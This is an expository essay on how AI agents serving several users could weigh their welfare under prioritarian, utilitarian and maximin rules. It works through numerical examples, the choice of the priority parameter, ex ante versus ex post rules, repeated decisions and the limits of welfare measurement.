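Because the weights depend on rank, a user who is unaffected by a decision can change which option scores higher. In an example from the encyclopedia, with the three people here called A, B and C, a decision would raise A from 50 to 54 and lower B from 100 to 90. If C is at 70 either way, A is the worst off and A's gain counts three times, so the score rises from 390 to 392. If C is at 10 either way, A is only second worst off and the gain counts twice, so the score falls from 230 to 228. The assistant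 would therefore help A only in the first case.

The encyclopedia defends separability by adapting Parfit's argument that research into how well the ancient Egyptians lived can't be relevant to what people should do now. This argument is weaker for users of one assistant, who may well compare themselves with one another. A better reason to want separability in an agent is practical. An assistant with 500 users that is choosing between two of them can ignore the other 498 under a separable rule, but needs everybody's welfare number under a generalised Gini rule.

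Anyone who accepts all five conditions has to use a prioritarian rule. The encyclopedia reports a proof that no other welfarist ranking satisfies Pigou–Dalton, separability and continuity together. The proof determines the general form of the formula but not which concave function to use. It also doesn't oblige anyone to accept the conditions. Utilitarians reject Pigou–Dalton, and people who believe in absolute priority for the worse off reject continuity.

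### The power family

Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, narrow the choice with one more condition. Multiplying every welfare number by the same positive amount should leave the ranking as it was, since a scale from 0 to 200 can describe the same situations as a scale from 0 to 100. Only one family of prioritarian rules meets this condition, and each member of it corresponds to a value of the priority parameter γ above zero:

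$$\sum_i \frac{w_i(x)^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} \quad (\gamma \neq 1), \qquad \sum_i \log w_i(x) \quad (\gamma = 1)$$

Economists call this formula the Atkinson family. At γ = 0 it reduces to the utilitarian sum, at γ = 0.5 it ranks options by the sum of square roots, and as γ grows without limit the ranking approaches leximin. When γ is above 1, higher welfare makes $w^{1-\gamma}$ smaller, so dividing by 1 − γ, which is then negative, ensures that higher welfare still raises the score.

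Computer scientists often use the same family in a different form, the power mean:

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i(x)^{p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p = 1-\gamma$$

*Optimal Voting* (2026), for example, uses the power mean to judge how well voting rules serve voters. The power mean ranks options exactly as the sum does, but its value is easier to interpret because it is the welfare level that would give the same score if every user had it. For the three colleagues, it works out as follows.

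| γ | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 34.0 | Option 1 |
| 0.5 | 43.8 | 44.1 | 34.0 | Option 2 |
| 1 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 34.0 | Option 2 |
| 2 | 23.2 | 41.5 | 33.9 | Option 2 |
| 5 | 13.2 | 37.3 | 33.8 | Option 2 |
| 10.5 | 11.2 | 33.6 | 33.6 | Nearly tied |
| 20 | 10.6 | 31.8 | 33.3 | Option 3 |
| Limit | 10.0 | 30.0 | 32.0 | Option 3 |

Option 1 ranks first until γ reaches about 0.47, option 2 from there to about 10.5, and option 3 above that. A designer who was sure that γ should be between 1 and 5 could therefore choose option 2 without settling on an exact value. Option 3 ranks first only at such high values because A gains little from it compared with what B and C lose, and because A's starting level is not far below B's.

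Under this formula, a small gain in welfare for a user at level $w$ raises the score by about $w^{-\gamma}$ times the gain. The next table compares a user at 10, A's level under option 1, with a user at 60, B's level.

| γ | Weight at 10 | Weight at 60 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.316 | 0.129 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0167 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.00028 | 36 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0000000013 | 7,776 |
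| 10.5 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 148 million |

Only the ratio of the users' weights affects a decision. As Adler and Treich show, a small gain counts $K^\gamma$ times as much for one user as for another who is $K$ times better off. B is six times better off than A, so the ratio is $6^\gamma$. At γ = 1, the assistant would make a small transfer from B to A even if almost five sixths of it were lost. At the value of γ where the choice switches to option 3, a small gain at level 10 counts about 148 million times as much as the same gain at level 60. Most people who find option 3 attractive would probably reject that ratio.

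Exponential functions are an alternative to the power family, and Lumer, in *Prioritarian Welfare Functions*, prefers them as the best model of prioritarian intuitions. An exponential rule scores each user as $-e^{-kw}$, with a larger $k$ giving more priority to the worse off. It fails the rescaling condition because, with $k$ = 0.01, it picks option 1, but doubling all the welfare numbers makes it pick option 2, although nobody's situation has changed. The power family has a different weakness in that it needs a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every welfare number would switch its choice at γ = 0.5 from option 2 to option 1.

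### Choosing the priority parameter

The most direct way to estimate a person's γ is to ask them about transfers. Suppose that B, at 60, could give up some welfare so that A, at 10, gains 0.1 of a point. Someone who would accept a loss to B of up to 0.6 has a γ of about 1, and someone who would accept up to 3.6 has a γ of about 2. A person's answers to several such questions at different welfare levels may well not fit any single γ, which would be a reason to doubt the formula or the answers.

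Health economists have long asked the public questions of this kind. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, surveyed 244 people online and found a median γ of 10.95, which in their setting gives health gains to the poorest fifth of the population six to seven times the weight of gains to the richest fifth. That is far less extreme than the table above might suggest, because lifetime health varies much less than the assistant's welfare numbers. A weight ratio of six to seven implies that the richest fifth are only about 19% healthier than the poorest. If a designer used 10.95 in the team assistant, a small gain to A at level 10 would count more than 300 million times as much as one to B at level 60, and the assistant would choose option 3. Designers therefore can't safely take a value of γ from one setting and use it in another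 where the gaps between people are much larger.

Surveys also disagree. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* reviews 15 British studies, of which eight found that people would give up some total health to reduce inequality, two found that they wouldn't, and five had mixed results. The highest parameter was 28.9. Three studies that described the groups by social class put it at 10.87 or more, while one that described them neutrally put it between 5.76 and 7.63. Respondents who are told the groups' social class may be objecting to the link between wealth and health as well as to poor health itself. Colleagues who differ only in how hard their requests are to complete seem more like the neutrally described groups. Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, adapted the usual questionnaire for American adults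 because there was little such evidence from the US, and an operator could similarly adapt it for an agent's users.

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes a value of 1.0 for how quickly the worth of extra consumption falls as people consume more, and cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. At 1.0, an extra pound is worth twice as much to someone who spends half as much. This value concerns how money turns into welfare, so a utilitarian can accept it, and Adler and Treich warn against confusing such numbers with γ. A designer who sums the logarithms of the hours the assistant spends on each user could make the same mistake, because that sum might simply be the utilitarian rule if each further hour does a user less good.

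Officials have not found a way to set distributional weights without judgement, even for money. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) reviews a method for weighting the benefits of transport schemes by who receives them. In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, Hammitt (2026) finds that every approach to estimating such weights needs strong assumptions, and concludes that analysts have to choose them by judgement.

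Another approach is to infer γ from a trusted person's past decisions. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) prove that a learner can do this from a manageable number of comparisons between options, even when some are wrong. They tested their method with realistic welfare functions for 18 people involved in a food-donation service, but simulated the decisions using a known formula. The method recovered γ from noisy comparisons less reliably when the formula favoured the worse off (γ = 2.62) than when it favoured the better off. They suggest that changing γ at such values has less effect on how well the formula fits the choices.

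In the example of the three colleagues, a manager who picks option 2 reveals only that their γ, if they have one, is between about 0.47 and 10.5. To narrow this range, a learner would need cases where the manager finds two options almost equally good. The learner would also reproduce any favouritism in the manager's choices.

A designer might also prefer γ = 1 for a formal reason. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) takes this value as its standard case and uses the example of an assistant that buys desserts for a household with conflicting tastes. The ranking then depends on the product of the welfare numbers, which is 48,000 for option 1, 81,000 for option 2 and 39,168 for option 3. Doubling all of A's numbers doubles all three products and leaves the order unchanged. A user who exaggerates everything by the same factor therefore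 gains nothing, and the designer doesn't need to put different users on exactly the same scale. This makes measurement easier, but it gives no moral reason to think that 1 is the right amount of priority.

The designer can also leave γ open and show what depends on it. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, look for a small set of policies that includes, for any γ from zero upwards, at least one that comes close to the best attainable power mean. One of their tests used data from an Indian health programme for mothers, in which health workers can phone only some of the participants each week. A single policy reached at least 92% of the best attainable value for every γ in this range, and two policies reached 98%. In a simulated relief effort after a natural disaster, a single policy reached only 71%, and four were needed to exceed 99%.

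By the same test, option 2 is the only one that reaches at least 90% for the three colleagues at every value of γ. Its worst result is at γ = 0, where it scores 45 against 50. An operator could reasonably adopt it without resolving the argument between utilitarians and followers of Rawls. When no option does this well across the range, somebody still has to choose, but reporting the results for several values at least shows users what they disagree about.

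### Whether any choice is arbitrary

Some critics reject prioritarianism because it requires this judgement. The economist Partha Dasgupta, whom Adler and Treich quote, called it an "ad hoc ethical principle". Adler and Treich reply that it rests on the Pigou–Dalton condition, which is a good defence of giving some priority to the worse off but not of any particular amount. Parfit accepted that people must use their judgement about the amount. The utilitarian rule also requires a judgement, since setting γ to zero is a choice, and someone who finds Pigou–Dalton convincing will think it the wrong one.

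Nebel and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*, raise a more damaging objection. They argue that our judgements conflict, because a modest priority when the stakes are small commits a prioritarian to an extreme priority when they are large. Suppose somebody prefers two users both being at 100 to one being at 99.05 and the other at 101. This preference seems harmless, since it lowers the total by only 0.05 points to spare one user a loss. Within the power family, though, that person must also refuse to let one user fall from 100 to 80 for any gain to the other, however large.

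This happens because, when γ is above 1, one user can add only a limited amount to the score. At γ = 2, each user's score is −1 divided by their welfare number, which is always below zero. Two users at 100 score −0.02 together. If one of them falls to 50, that user alone scores −0.02, so even unlimited welfare for the other could not make up the loss. The smallest loss that no gain to the other user can outweigh is half of a user's welfare at γ = 2, about 16% at γ = 5 and about 7% at γ = 10.5. Preferring two users at 100 to users at 99.05 and 101 requires a γ of roughly 5.3 or more. At γ = 1 there is no limit on what one user can add, and doubling one user's welfare exactly offsets halving the other's, but the formula then prefers 99.05 and 101.

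Generalised Gini rules avoid this result, but Nebel and Stefánsson show that these rules have similar problems. Some prioritarians may answer that nobody has reliable intuitions about tiny percentages of welfare. Nebel and Stefánsson respond that people who distrust such intuitions have no basis left for choosing how much priority to give the worse off.

The objection has less force against an agent with a narrow job. A month's budget can't give C unlimited welfare, so the designer of the team assistant only needs a γ that gives acceptable answers for the gains and losses the assistant can cause. The designer can check this by working through a few dozen realistic cases with the users. The dilemma remains for an agent that both chooses the music in a shared house and manages a resident's medication, because one value of γ would have to cover very small and very large stakes.

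### Fixed weights for role or authority

Designers sometimes want certain users to count for more because of who they are, such as an engineer on call or the head of a department. They can do this by giving each user a fixed weight $a_i$:

$$\sum_i a_i\, \frac{w_i(x)^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

The priority weights in Yang and colleagues' sum are of this kind, and have nothing to do with who is worse off.

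In a single decision, giving one user a fixed extra weight can lead to the same choice as giving priority to the worse off. If the assistant adds up the users' welfare but counts A's twice, option 2 beats option 1 by 165 to 160, just as it wins at γ = 0.5. Suppose that A and C change places the next month, so that option 1 gives A 80 and C 10, while option 2 gives A 60 and C 30. An assistant that still counts A's welfare twice picks option 1 by 230 to 195. A prioritarian assistant picks option 2 again, because it gives extra weight to whoever is worse off. Its rule therefore satisfies anonymity, which a fixed double weight for A violates.

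When a formula contains both fixed weights and priority to the worse off, a small gain to user $i$ counts for $a_i w_i^{-\gamma}$, so the priority can easily outweigh a fixed weight. If B is on call at level 60 and A is at 10, B's fixed weight must be more than 6 times A's to put B first at γ = 1, and more than 36 times at γ = 2. Fixed weights drop out completely at the maximin end of the family, as Pardeshi and colleagues note. An operator who raised γ to help struggling users could cancel B's precedence by accident.

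A weight's effect also depends on where it is placed in the formula. If a programmer multiplies B's welfare numbers by 3 before transforming them, to give B more importance, this works only when γ is below 1. At γ = 1 it changes nothing, and at γ = 2 it cuts the weight on B's gains to a third, because B now enters the formula as three times better off. If B must come first during an outage, a separate priority rule is safer than any weight.

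## Uncertain results and repeated decisions

The formulas for giving priority to the worse off need one definite welfare number for each user under each option. Agents seldom have these numbers, because a search may turn up nothing and a repair may break something else. An agent also serves the same people repeatedly, so a user who comes last today may come first tomorrow. In both cases, designers must choose whether the agent applies its concave function to each separate result or first combines each user's results and then applies the function to the combination.

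### Before or after chance has played out

Suppose A and B both need the team assistant this week. It can toss a coin and give the winner its full attention, which leaves the winner at 80 and the loser at 20. Or it can split its time between them, which leaves both at 50 for certain.

Write $\pi_s$ for the probability of a state of affairs $s$, such as the coin landing heads, and $w_i(s)$ for user $i$'s welfare number in that state. The ex post prioritarian rule scores every possible result with the concave function $g$, and then averages the scores:

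$$\sum_s \pi_s \sum_i g(w_i(s))$$

The ex ante rule works out each user's expected welfare first, and applies the function to that:

$$\sum_i g\Big(\sum_s \pi_s\, w_i(s)\Big)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a third rule. It converts each possible result into the level that would be equally good if everybody had it, then averages those levels. If $g$ belongs to the power family, each level is a power mean. The next table gives the scores for the coin toss and the split using square roots. It includes a split that leaves both users at 49, because an assistant that keeps switching between two projects probably wastes some time.

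| Rule | Coin toss | Both at 50 | Both at 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (expected sum) | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Ex ante | 14.14 | 14.14 | 14.00 |
| Ex post | 13.42 | 14.14 | 14.00 |
| Expected equal level | 45 | 50 | 49 |

The ex ante rule ranks the coin toss and 50 each equally, because both users expect 50 either way. If the even split loses a point, the rule ranks the coin toss higher. The ex post rule ranks the even split higher as long as both users end up above 45. Giving more priority to the worse off lowers this threshold, to 40 at γ = 1 and 32 at γ = 2. At γ = 2, the assistant would therefore choose 33 for both users over a coin toss from which each could expect 50.

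### Two conditions that clash

The disagreement over giving each user 49 comes from two conditions that look hard to reject. State dominance holds that one option is better than another if its result is better however chance turns out. Ex ante Pareto holds that one option is better than another if it gives at least one user better prospects and no user worse ones. Most of the literature assumes that the value of a prospect to the person who faces it is that person's expected welfare.

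No prioritarian rule can satisfy both state dominance and ex ante Pareto when an agent must choose between an equal split and a fair coin flip between (80, 20) and (20, 80). Pigou–Dalton implies that (50, 50) is better than either outcome of the flip. Continuity implies that a split giving each user slightly less than 50 is also better than either, if the reduction is small enough. This split has the better result whichever way the coin lands, so state dominance requires it. But each user expects 50 from the coin flip and less than 50 from the split, so ex ante Pareto requires the coin flip.

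Prioritarians have to give up one condition, and either choice creates a problem for an agent. The ex ante rule violates state dominance. Once an assistant following it has tossed the coin and A has won, nothing is uncertain, and the same rule scores the result at 13.42 and a split at 14.00. Unless its designer binds it to the toss, the assistant will have reason to cancel the result, whoever wins. The ex post rule violates ex ante Pareto and gives no value to a fair chance. It scores both the coin toss and giving A the whole week at 13.42. If the assistant's time could not be divided, the rule would give it no reason to toss a coin instead of favouring A every time.

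Utilitarians avoid the clash because both conditions favour the coin. The sum is 100 whichever way it lands, compared with 98 if both users end at 49. Harsanyi built a general argument on this, separate from his argument about the original position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, his theorem shows that a moral ranking must be utilitarian if it follows expected utility theory, treats users anonymously and respects ex ante Pareto, provided that prospects are worth their expected welfare. A utilitarian can then object that an ex post agent will sometimes impose an arrangement that is worse, in expectation, for every user.

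Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raise a related objection involving only one person. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells with numbers, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and needs treatment before anyone knows which. The treatment for the severe impairment would leave her at a welfare level of 4 if her impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight. The treatment for the slight impairment would leave her at 2 if it is severe and 10 if it is slight. The second treatment gives her higher expected welfare, 6 against 5.5, but the ex post rule with square roots favors the first, by 2.32 to 2.29. No one else's interests are at stake, so an agent that followed this rule for a single user would be more cautious than the user's own interests warrant.

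### How prioritarians reply

Some prioritarians respond to the case of Anandi by saying that their view is a way to resolve conflicts between people, so it doesn't apply when only one person is involved. Designers can easily adopt this answer by having the agent choose by expected welfare whenever a choice affects a single user. This answer doesn't resolve the coin toss, because A and B do compete there.

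Prioritarians can also point out that the clash affects every ranking that satisfies Pigou–Dalton, including leximin and the generalised Gini rules. Utilitarians avoid it only because they are indifferent between (80, 20) and (50, 50), which is what prioritarians object to. This reply shows that the clash is widespread, but does not make it any less serious.

A better reply is to question whether ex ante Pareto should bind the agent in a case like this. Everybody knows before the toss that one colleague will end the week at 20. The coin toss benefits each of them only in expectation, and only because nobody yet knows who will lose. The philosopher Nils Holtug goes further and holds that the results people actually get matter, while expectations are at most a guide. An agent can't act on results it can't foresee, so a designer who agrees with Holtug still has to give it a procedure for uncertain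 cases, which may well be the ex post rule.

The remaining reply is to reject the premise that a prospect is worth its expected welfare. A person at 50 might reasonably give more weight to an even chance of losing 30 points than to an even chance of gaining 30. Suppose the value of a prospect is the expected square root of welfare. The coin toss is then worth only as much to each colleague as 45 for certain, so both are better off with 49. The ex post rule now satisfies ex ante Pareto, and the utilitarian sum violates it because the sum is still higher for the coin toss. If a prospect is valued by the expectation of a concave function of welfare, the reasoning behind Harsanyi's theorem also leads to a prioritarian ranking that uses that function.

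This result depends on people's caution about their own welfare having the same shape as the moral priority for the worse off. If the two functions differ, the ex post rule violates ex ante Pareto again, and so does the utilitarian one. Users also differ in how cautious they are, but the encyclopedia assumes one function for everybody because separate functions create further difficulties. A designer who takes this route lets users' attitudes to risk, rather than moral judgement, determine the priority parameter. Anyone who thinks A has a stronger claim because A is badly off, and not because people dislike gambling, has reason to be dissatisfied with that.

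### What a learning agent maximises

The choice between ex ante and ex post also arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy according to the rewards that follow. With several users, each user has a separate stream of rewards. A user's return is the total over one complete run, or episode. If $G$ is the list of all users' returns and $W$ is a welfare function, a designer can train the agent to maximise either of these:

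$$\mathbb{E}[W(G)] \qquad \text{or} \qquad W(\mathbb{E}[G])$$

The expected welfare score of the returns corresponds to the ex post rule, and the welfare score of the expected returns corresponds to the ex ante rule. When $W$ is concave, the ex post score is never larger than the ex ante score.

Fan and colleagues show with a two-user example that these targets can lead to different policies. One policy gives a return of 1 to one user, chosen at random with equal probability, and 0 to the other. A second policy always gives each user slightly less than 0.5, say 0.49. At γ = 1, their standard case, the first policy scores 0 in every episode because one user always gets nothing, so the second policy has the higher expected score. But each user's expected return under the first policy is 0.5, so the score of its expected returns is 0.5, higher than the second policy's 0.49. Fan and colleagues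 train on the expected score to avoid counting a policy as fair when it is fair only on average and unfair in every episode.

The right target depends on what an episode represents. If it is one day of an office assistant's work, fairness on average may be all that colleagues want, since a later good day can make up for a bad one. If it is a resident's whole course of treatment, no later episode can make up for a bad result.

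The expected score is also harder to optimize. Under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best expected score in every case, although efficient methods exist for the other target. The agent also needs a record of past returns. In a three-user version of another example from Fan and colleagues, one randomly chosen user gets a point, and the agent then picks two users to receive a point each. An agent that remembers who got the first point can pick the other two, so that everyone ends with one. An agent that sees only the present situation has to guess, and two-thirds of the time it leaves one user with nothing.

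### Taking turns

Suppose every week offers the same three options, which add (10, 0), (0, 10) or (3, 3) to what A and B have received. If the assistant applies maximin to each week separately, it always chooses (3, 3), and after two weeks both users have 6. If it alternated between (10, 0) and (0, 10), both would have 10. Applying a prioritarian rule to each week separately also leads to (3, 3), and the same loss, for any γ above about 0.42. A utilitarian rule yields 10 points a week but ranks (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally, so it might give A all 20 points over the two weeks.

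Keeping a record does not always fix this. The next table shows A's and B's totals after each week. The middle two rows are for agents that add each option to the record and choose the best resulting totals, without planning further ahead.

| Rule | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin, each week alone | (3, 3) | (6, 6) | (9, 9) | (12, 12) |
| Maximin on the totals so far | (3, 3) | (6, 6) | (9, 9) | (12, 12) |
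| Square roots on the totals so far | (3, 3) | (13, 3) | (13, 13) | (23, 13) |
| Planned turns | (10, 0) | (10, 10) | (20, 10) | (20, 20) |

An agent that uses maximin with a record never starts taking turns, because the first turn always leaves one user behind for a week. An agent that uses the square-root rule starts in the second week, because the rule allows a temporary gap when the gain is large enough. To get the full benefit from the start, an agent has to judge whole sequences of decisions by their final totals.

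In such a plan, the user who goes second bears the risk that the second week never happens. If it happens with probability $q$, B can expect $10q$ from waiting and $3 + 3q$ from sharing. Waiting is better for B only if $q$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. There is good reason to share now if the project may be cancelled next week or a colleague is about to leave.

Turn-taking also leaves the worst-off user worse off after one week than necessary. In *Fairness in Repeated Matching*, Lim, Neoh and Teh (2025) compare sequences that are best for the worst-off user at the end with sequences that are best for the worst-off user after every round. In their model, every user receives exactly one item in each round, and the same items return every time. With two users, some sequence always meets both standards. The assistant's three options do not fit this model, so the guarantee does not cover them.

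With three users it can fail even in their model. In their example, the three users value the items as follows.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| User 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| User 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Everyone can reach 6 after two rounds, but only if somebody has just 1 after the first, whichever order the two rounds come in. A different first round would have given everyone at least 2, but an agent that insisted on this would leave the worst-off user with at most 5 at the end. The sacrifice is small here, and Lim and colleagues prove that an efficient method can keep the shortfall after every round below a limit that does not grow with the number of rounds. In their model, the conflict between the final result and the results along the way therefore matters less as the number of rounds increases.

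### Several agents that each apply maximin

A planner that controls every round can favor each user in turn, but separate agents often can't, because each sees only its own decision. Suppose two scholarship committees make awards to the same two students, Dana and Eli. The first committee can give Dana 2 and Eli 5, or give both 2. The second can give Dana 6 and Eli 2, or give both 2. On a strict reading of the difference principle, an inequality has to benefit whoever is worst off. Neither student's larger award would benefit the other, so both committees choose equal awards. Each student ends with 4, whereas the unequal awards would have given Dana 8 and Eli 7 in total.

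The example needs a small change before it counts against maximin, because maximin ranks (2, 5) and (2, 2) equally and leximin prefers (2, 5). If the equal awards are 2.1 instead of 2, both rules choose them, and the students end with 4.2 each even though the worse-off one could have had 7.

D. W. Haslett made a similar point about whole economies in 1985. Edward (2021) explains in *Objections to John Rawls's difference principle* that Haslett imagined a society making three economic choices in succession without knowing what the later ones will be. The worst-off group ends up with less if the society applies the difference principle to each choice than if it maximises the total gain each time.

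Even if every part of a system follows the difference principle, the system as a whole may not. *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* (Franke, 2024) describes this as the lack of an aggregation property. Rawls can accept this because he meant the principle for the basic structure of society, but a designer who builds maximin into a dozen separate agents cannot.

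The damage local maximin does depends on whether the unequal options keep disadvantaging the same person. In the scholarship example, the unequal awards favour different students. If the second committee's unequal option gave Dana 2 and Eli 6 instead, the two unequal awards would leave Dana with 4 and Eli with 11, while two equal awards of 2.1 would give Dana 4.2. Local maximin would then be the right policy for the worst-off student. Agents that rely on similar information about people may well disadvantage the same ones repeatedly. An operator needs to check whether this is happening before letting each agent choose the option with the larger total in the hope that the losses will even out.

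Correction could also come from outside the agents. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a reply to Franke, argues that applying the principle locally is not enough for fairness across a society, and suggests that taxing billionaires or paying a universal basic income may do more. A company could similarly let each agent use its budget efficiently and give extra budget to employees who have fared badly overall across the agents. This works only for losses that a larger budget can compensate for.

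### Which period and whose records

Prioritarians usually apply their formula to welfare over a whole life, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the alternative of applying it to welfare at particular times. An office assistant could hardly use lifetime welfare, because it doesn't know it, employees would probably object if it tried to find out, and one bad week barely changes a lifetime total. But a single week may be too short, since employees who take turns may be treated unequally in any one week. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, argue that fairness often depends on the history of a process, and that people often need to assess it during the process as well as at the end.

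A sensible test for the length of the period is whether later help can make up for earlier neglect. If a colleague's report waits until Thursday, extra help on Friday may make up for the delay, so the assistant can balance its service over a month. But a resident who misses this evening's medication gains nothing from a double dose tomorrow, so the household robot has to protect everyone's minimum for medication every time, even if it shares out the tidying over a year.

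Complete records can also produce unfair results. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, describe a system whose only user for ten rounds is Alice. When Bob joins, an agent that equalises all-time totals may serve mainly Bob until he has caught up, although Alice took nothing from him. They propose an agent that gradually forgets. In each round it multiplies every user's total by a memory factor $m$ between 0 and 1, which is unrelated to the priority parameter, and adds the new benefit $u_i$:

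$$Z_i^{\text{new}} = m\, Z_i^{\text{old}} + u_i$$

When $m$ = 0, only the present round counts, and when $m$ = 1, past benefits keep their full weight. A past benefit loses half its weight in about seven rounds at $m$ = 0.9 and in about 69 rounds at $m$ = 0.99.

Kumar and Yeoh also give a technical reason for forgetting. They trained an agent to allocate two resources per round among ten users, two of whom consistently gained more from them. Agents with complete records learned to share fairly over 500 rounds, but over 10,000 rounds they did no better than agents with no memory, while agents with suitable memory factors still succeeded. Kumar and Yeoh attribute the failure to totals that grow without limit. This limitation of the learning method is not a moral reason to ignore an old disadvantage. Forgetting is also a poor remedy for Bob's late arrival, because it erases the record of real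 neglect at the same rate. The designer could instead compare users only over the rounds in which both were present.

Where several agents serve the same people, somebody must decide whether the agents share their records. If A came last with the team assistant, the meeting scheduler and the computing cluster, each agent might see only one modest shortfall, and none would see that A was the worst-off user overall. A shared record would reveal this, but it would also show every agent how each employee had fared with the others. Even a complete shared record would cover only what the agents had done, so it could miss that someone they had all served well was having the worst month on the team.

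## Measuring welfare well enough to rank users

A designer has to look beyond the agents' own records for welfare numbers. How good those numbers must be depends on which rule the designer will apply to them.

### What each rule needs to know

Maximin and leximin need level comparisons, such as the judgement that A is worse off under option 1 than B is under option 3, but they don't need the size of the difference. Replacing each of the nine welfare numbers in the example with its square root keeps them in the same order, so maximin still picks option 3. The utilitarian rule switches from option 1 to option 2, because option 1 now sums to 19.85 and option 2 to 19.93.

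The utilitarian rule needs only to compare differences in welfare, not levels. For example, it needs the judgement that A gains more from a move to option 2 than B loses. Adding 100 to all of A's numbers leaves A's gains and losses unchanged, so the rule still picks option 1. Maximin, however, switches from option 3 to option 1, because A now looks like the best-off user and B's 60 there is the highest minimum.

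A prioritarian rule needs comparable measures of both users' gains and their welfare levels, since it weights each gain by the level of the user who receives it. The power family also needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Its weights depend on how many times better off one user is than another, and such ratios are meaningless if the zero is arbitrary, just as 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C.

| Rule | Level comparisons | Difference comparisons | Anything else |
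|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and leximin | Yes | No | No |
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | No |
| Prioritarian, power family | Yes | Yes | A meaningful zero |
| Prioritarian, exponential | Yes | Yes | A fixed unit |

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's way out

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem covers the case where one person's welfare cannot be compared with another's at all. Arrow held "that interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", so he considered methods that use only each person's own ranking of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out his conditions. The method must produce a consistent order from any set of rankings. It must rank one option above another if everybody prefers it, compare any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and not copy the same person's ranking every time. Arrow proved that no method meets all these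 conditions when there are three or more options.

In the example, A ranks the options 3-2-1, while B and C rank them 1-2-3, so an assistant using majority vote would choose option 1. Next month the three colleagues might rank their options 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Majorities would then prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and the vote would have no winner. Rankings also don't show how badly off anyone is. If A had 70, 90 and 92 under the three options, A would rank them as before but would no longer be the obvious person to help.

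The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't help if nobody can compare those strengths between people. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) explains that, without such comparisons, a ranking has to follow one named person if small changes in welfare never make it jump and it favours any change that benefits everyone. Under these conditions, the team assistant could always do what C wants, but it could not balance C's welfare against A's.

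Sen avoided Arrow's impossibility result by allowing welfare comparisons between people. Maximin satisfies the rest of Arrow's conditions if people's welfare levels can be compared, and the utilitarian rule does if the sizes of their gains and losses can be. Even a shared zero point is enough for a crude rule that minimises the number of people below it. A household robot could count the residents who have not had their medication without measuring anything else about them, but it would ignore how badly each one needed it.

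An agent that can compare only users' welfare levels has few rules to choose from. According to Blackorby and Bossert, a continuous ranking that treats users anonymously and favours changes that benefit everyone must then depend only on the user in a single position, such as the worst-off, the middle or the best-off. This gives a designer with poor data a practical reason to use maximin, but only a weak moral one, because being unable to measure B's loss does not make it small.

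Prioritarians need more than comparisons of welfare levels and differences. The economists Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that, with three or more users and a welfare scale with no fixed zero or unit, a standard list of conditions that includes separability allows only leximin and rules that agree with the utilitarian one except in ties.

### Trouble at and below zero

For a team assistant, zero might mean being no better off than without the assistant. A user whose files it has deleted would then be below zero, where the power family gives undefined or perverse scores. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, regards this as a reason to reject the family. At γ = 0.5, the formula would involve the square root of a negative number. At γ = 3, a user already below zero would score higher if made even worse off. At γ = 2, a user at −1 scores 1 and a user at 80 scores −0.0125, so wrecking somebody's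 work would count as an improvement. Even a small chance of such a result is enough to spoil the calculation, because the agent must average over all possible outcomes.

One repair is to set the zero in each decision at the worst level anyone could end up at. Nebel shows why this fails. Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and somebody can give each of them 1 unit or give Bob alone 3. With their present level as zero, the square-root rule ranks (1, 1) above (0, 3), so both get help. Now add a third option that makes each of them 100 units worse off. The zero drops by 100, the first two options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the rule ranks the second higher, so only Bob gets help. Anyone who could add a terrible option to the agent's list could change its decision.

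Nebel proposes treating welfare as a quantity with a unit, like a mass of 5 kilograms. Doubling all the numbers can then mean either that everyone is twice as well off or that the unit is half the size. A rule may reasonably change its ranking in the first case but not in the second. The exponential rule seemed defective because it picked option 1 with $k$ = 0.01 and option 2 after all the numbers doubled. But $k$ is an amount per unit of welfare, so if the unit is half the size, $k$ becomes 0.005 and the rule picks option 1 again.

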